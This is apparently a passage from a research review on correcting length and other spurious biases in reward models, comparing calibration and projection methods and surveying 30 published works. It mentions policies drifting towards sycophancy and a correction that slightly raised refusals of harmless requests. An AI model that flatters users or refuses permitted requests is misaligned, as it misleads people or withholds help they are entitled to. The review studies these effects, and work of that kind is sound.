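The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average. Where they are better, it also removes reward for their quality. Huang and colleagues therefore add a constant that controls the strength of the correction, but the user has to choose its value.

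They report good results in three settings. On RewardBench, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models, compared with a little over 2 points for a simple length penalty. Five models got worse, by about a point at most. Some of the gain may come from the benchmark favouring short answers. Combining the correction with the length penalty raised the gain to 3.11 points. Lamparth and colleagues report that the best setting on RewardBench subtracted about 1.4 times the estimated bias.

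Huang and colleagues also used eight reward models to rank 184 language models and compared the rankings with human votes on the website Chatbot Arena. After length correction, one reward model's rank correlation with the votes rose from 0.766 to 0.914. For another, agreement with a later version of the human ranking fell from 0.868 to 0.822.

In the third setting, they trained policies with DPO. Two reward models each scored five answers per prompt from two language models, and the best and worst answers formed the training pairs. Correcting the scores raised the policies' length-adjusted win rates by 6.8 to 9.6 points, while a length penalty raised them by 3.1 to 8.2. The correction also recovered part of the accuracy lost under ordinary DPO on eight other benchmarks. The paper gives only the average for these, so accuracy could still have fallen on one of them.

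Huang and colleagues say the method generalises to other biases because a developer can repeat the procedure with a count of a different feature. Applying it to headings, lists and bold text raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points. This doesn't show that correcting for length protects against biases the developer hasn't identified.

### Removing a direction from the internal state

The projection that Fein and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 works inside the reward model. As described earlier, it removes the part of the model's final internal state h that lies along a direction p. To find p for length, they subtract the average state for a set of short answers from the average for a set of long ones and scale the result to length 1. If the model's last layer computes the score as w · h, the corrected score is

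$$r' = r-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

This is the same edit BiasReducer makes when λ = 1, although the two methods estimate the direction differently. The amount subtracted depends on how the model represents the text, so two answers with the same number of characters can get different corrections.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to a wrong one. Fein and colleagues tested the models with concise and wordy solutions to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

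| Reward model | Concise, original (%) | Concise, corrected (%) | Wordy, original (%) | Wordy, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-8B) | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

The correction narrowed the gap between concise and wordy solutions for every model, whether the model had favoured or penalised wordiness. DeBERTa's high accuracy on wordy solutions had come from its bias towards length, and without that bias its accuracy was no better than chance.

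Fein and colleagues found the direction in mathematics solutions, then applied it to RewardBench 2, which covers many other kinds of prompt. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The test was lenient because they accepted a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard.

The effect on length bias was harder to interpret. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. The other four models started with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, and the correction raised each one slightly. Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended effect, because these models had penalised wordy mathematics solutions. A developer who looked only at RewardBench 2 would conclude that the correction had worsened these models' length bias. The correlations mix answers to different prompts, so they can't show whether a model prefers the longer of two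 answers to the same prompt.

A similar correction for uncertainty gave a clearer result on RewardBench 2. It changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much uncertainty each answer in these cases expressed. The newly preferred answers averaged 3.3, and the previously preferred ones averaged 2.4.

### Choosing among 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and GSM8K. Each of the same five reward models, with and without each correction, then picked the answer it scored highest. The researchers tested the corrections on 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K prompts, after fitting them on other prompts from the same source. For AlpacaEval, they estimated a new length direction from the longest and shortest answers to 293 prompts, so the results don't show whether a direction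 found in mathematics solutions works on general instructions.

They measured the correlation between score and length in two ways. The pooled correlation uses the answers to all prompts together. The within-prompt correlation is computed separately over the 64 answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation measures a preference that can affect which answer it picks.

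Huang and colleagues had used a pooled correlation, and by that measure their calibration succeeded again. The average size of the correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The within-prompt results were very different. The win rate in the table compares the answer the corrected model chose with the one the original chose, after adjusting for length, so 50% means no change.

| AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After projection | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, projection (%) |
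|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-V2 | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |

After calibration, the four stronger models all preferred shorter answers to the same prompt. For three of them, this preference was stronger than the original one had been in either direction. On GSM8K, calibration pushed the models the other way:

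| GSM8K | Within-prompt correlation, original | After calibration | After projection | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, calibration (%) | Accuracy, projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-V2 | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
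| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 65.7 |

The four stronger models showed almost no length preference on these problems until calibration made them all prefer longer solutions. The AllenAI model then picked about 29 fewer correct solutions out of 807. The other changes in accuracy after calibration were five questions or fewer in either direction.

Projection did better overall, raising the win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five models, which Lamparth and colleagues count as an improvement in true reward. The GSM8K results offer little support for this, because DeBERTa accounts for the whole gain in average accuracy and the other models changed by at most 0.2 points. The AllenAI model's win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst result for either method, although its within-prompt correlation had moved almost to zero. Projection may have removed a direction that also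 carried information about quality.

A smaller length correlation therefore did not guarantee better choices. Conversely, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's win rate rose to 51.2% after calibration, even though the calibrated model had the strongest length preference in the AlpacaEval table.

### How far to trust the comparison

Fein and colleagues report the same best-of-64 figures in their own paper, and the two papers share three authors. The results therefore come from one experiment, run partly by the designers of the method that did better. The researchers used one calibration setting for every reward model, as Huang and colleagues had done with theirs. They didn't try a weaker correction, which might have avoided some of the losses.

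The AlpacaEval differences are also small, and the significance tests may overstate their certainty. Lamparth and colleagues treat DeBERTa's 50.4% as significantly above 50%, which implies a standard error of about 0.2 points. For 512 independent comparisons that each end in a win or a loss, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. The true figure should be lower if the original and corrected models often chose the same answer, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

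A length-adjusted win rate still depends partly on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write answers of different lengths. The re-test's changes in within-prompt correlation are more convincing because they are larger and don't depend on a judge.

### How a pooled correlation can vanish

Calibration can create a length preference, as an invented example shows. Prompts A and B have two answers each, and the reward model scores both answers to a prompt equally. Prompt B's answers happen to be longer and score higher than prompt A's.

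| Prompt | Words | Original score | Amount subtracted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A | 200 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 300 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| B | 400 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Across all four answers, score and length correlate at 0.89, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that slope reduces the pooled correlation to zero. But the shorter answer to each prompt now leads by 0.8 points, so best-of-N will always choose it. The original model had no length preference between answers to the same prompt.

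If prompt A's answers had scored 4 and prompt B's had scored 2, the same procedure would have added 0.8 points per 100 words, and the longer answer would always win. Something like this may have happened on GSM8K, where harder problems probably lead to longer solutions that are more often wrong.

Projection largely avoids the problem because its direction comes from comparing long and short answers to the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out. Calibration could also avoid it by subtracting each prompt's average length and average score before fitting the curve. In the example, it would then find no length effect and leave the scores unchanged.

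This also helps to explain why Huang and colleagues' own policies improved. DPO with the uncorrected scores had made their policies' answers much longer, from 1,967 to 2,404 characters in one case, so those reward models probably gave higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt. In the re-test, calibration likewise reduced the within-prompt correlation between score and length for DeBERTa, where it had been strongest. The method seems most likely to overcorrect when a reward model has little within-prompt bias but its pooled scores still rise or fall with length.

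### Thirty published works

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or in preference training. They found evidence for 17 of the works, from a trained policy or best-of-N, on whether the correction raised or lowered true reward. The other 13 didn't measure this or didn't separate the correction's effect from other changes.

True reward fell in at least one setting for five of the 17. Two of these are the methods above, and the falls appeared only in the re-test. The other three are:

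- Singhal and colleagues' balanced training data, whose policy won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on one dataset but 57% on another.
- The same balancing method in a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues, where the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Bu and colleagues included it only for comparison, and the method they proposed won 37% and lost 28%.
- A length penalty for DPO that Park and colleagues published in 2024. At one training setting, it lowered the win rate for summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider the fall significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was.

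One bad setting is enough to put a work in this group, so five in 17 is not a failure rate. Huang and colleagues' method is included even though it improved all four of their DPO policies. The count also depends on how thoroughly the methods have been tested. Both methods that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested did worse for at least one reward model, and some of the others might too.

The remaining 12 works report only gains in true reward. They include RRM and Crome, which come closer than most to checking for side effects. RRM tracked the length of the policy's answers, but length was one of the features it was meant to correct. Crome tracked length and refusals of harmless requests. In best-of-N, refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with Crome than with the ordinary reward model at every value of N. Few of the other works would have detected this small increase.

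The 13 undetermined works include CARD, DIR and a sycophancy penalty that Papadatos and Freedman published in 2024. They showed that the penalty made the answers selected by best-of-N less sycophantic, but they didn't measure the quality of the answers.

None of the 30 surveyed works reported off-target drift across a stated set of spurious features, and none measured how confident a policy sounded, which is the feature that changed under the length penalty. BiasReducer, which isn't in the survey, measured verbosity and sycophancy in trained policies, but it targets both.

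### Why the gains remain unproven

As explained in the previous section, telling a clean success from the other outcomes requires measuring both the change in true reward and the drift in every untargeted spurious feature. The 12 works with gains provide an estimate of the change in true reward but little or nothing on the drift. Each could therefore be a clean success, or could have produced better answers while making the policy, for example, more sycophantic.

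A gain on one benchmark doesn't rule out a loss in true reward either, because the benchmark may not detect that loss. In the length penalty experiment, the multiple-choice test didn't detect it.

All 12 methods could still be working exactly as intended, since missing measurements are not evidence of harm. The survey does not estimate how many are. Its standard is also strict, because any detectable drift, even a small or welcome one, rules out a clean success.

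Much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Researchers who kept their policies' answers could measure confidence, sycophancy, formatting and refusals without retraining. The same applies to the best-of-64 experiment, where Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure off-target features. It is therefore unclear whether the four models that improved under projection also got worse on other biases.
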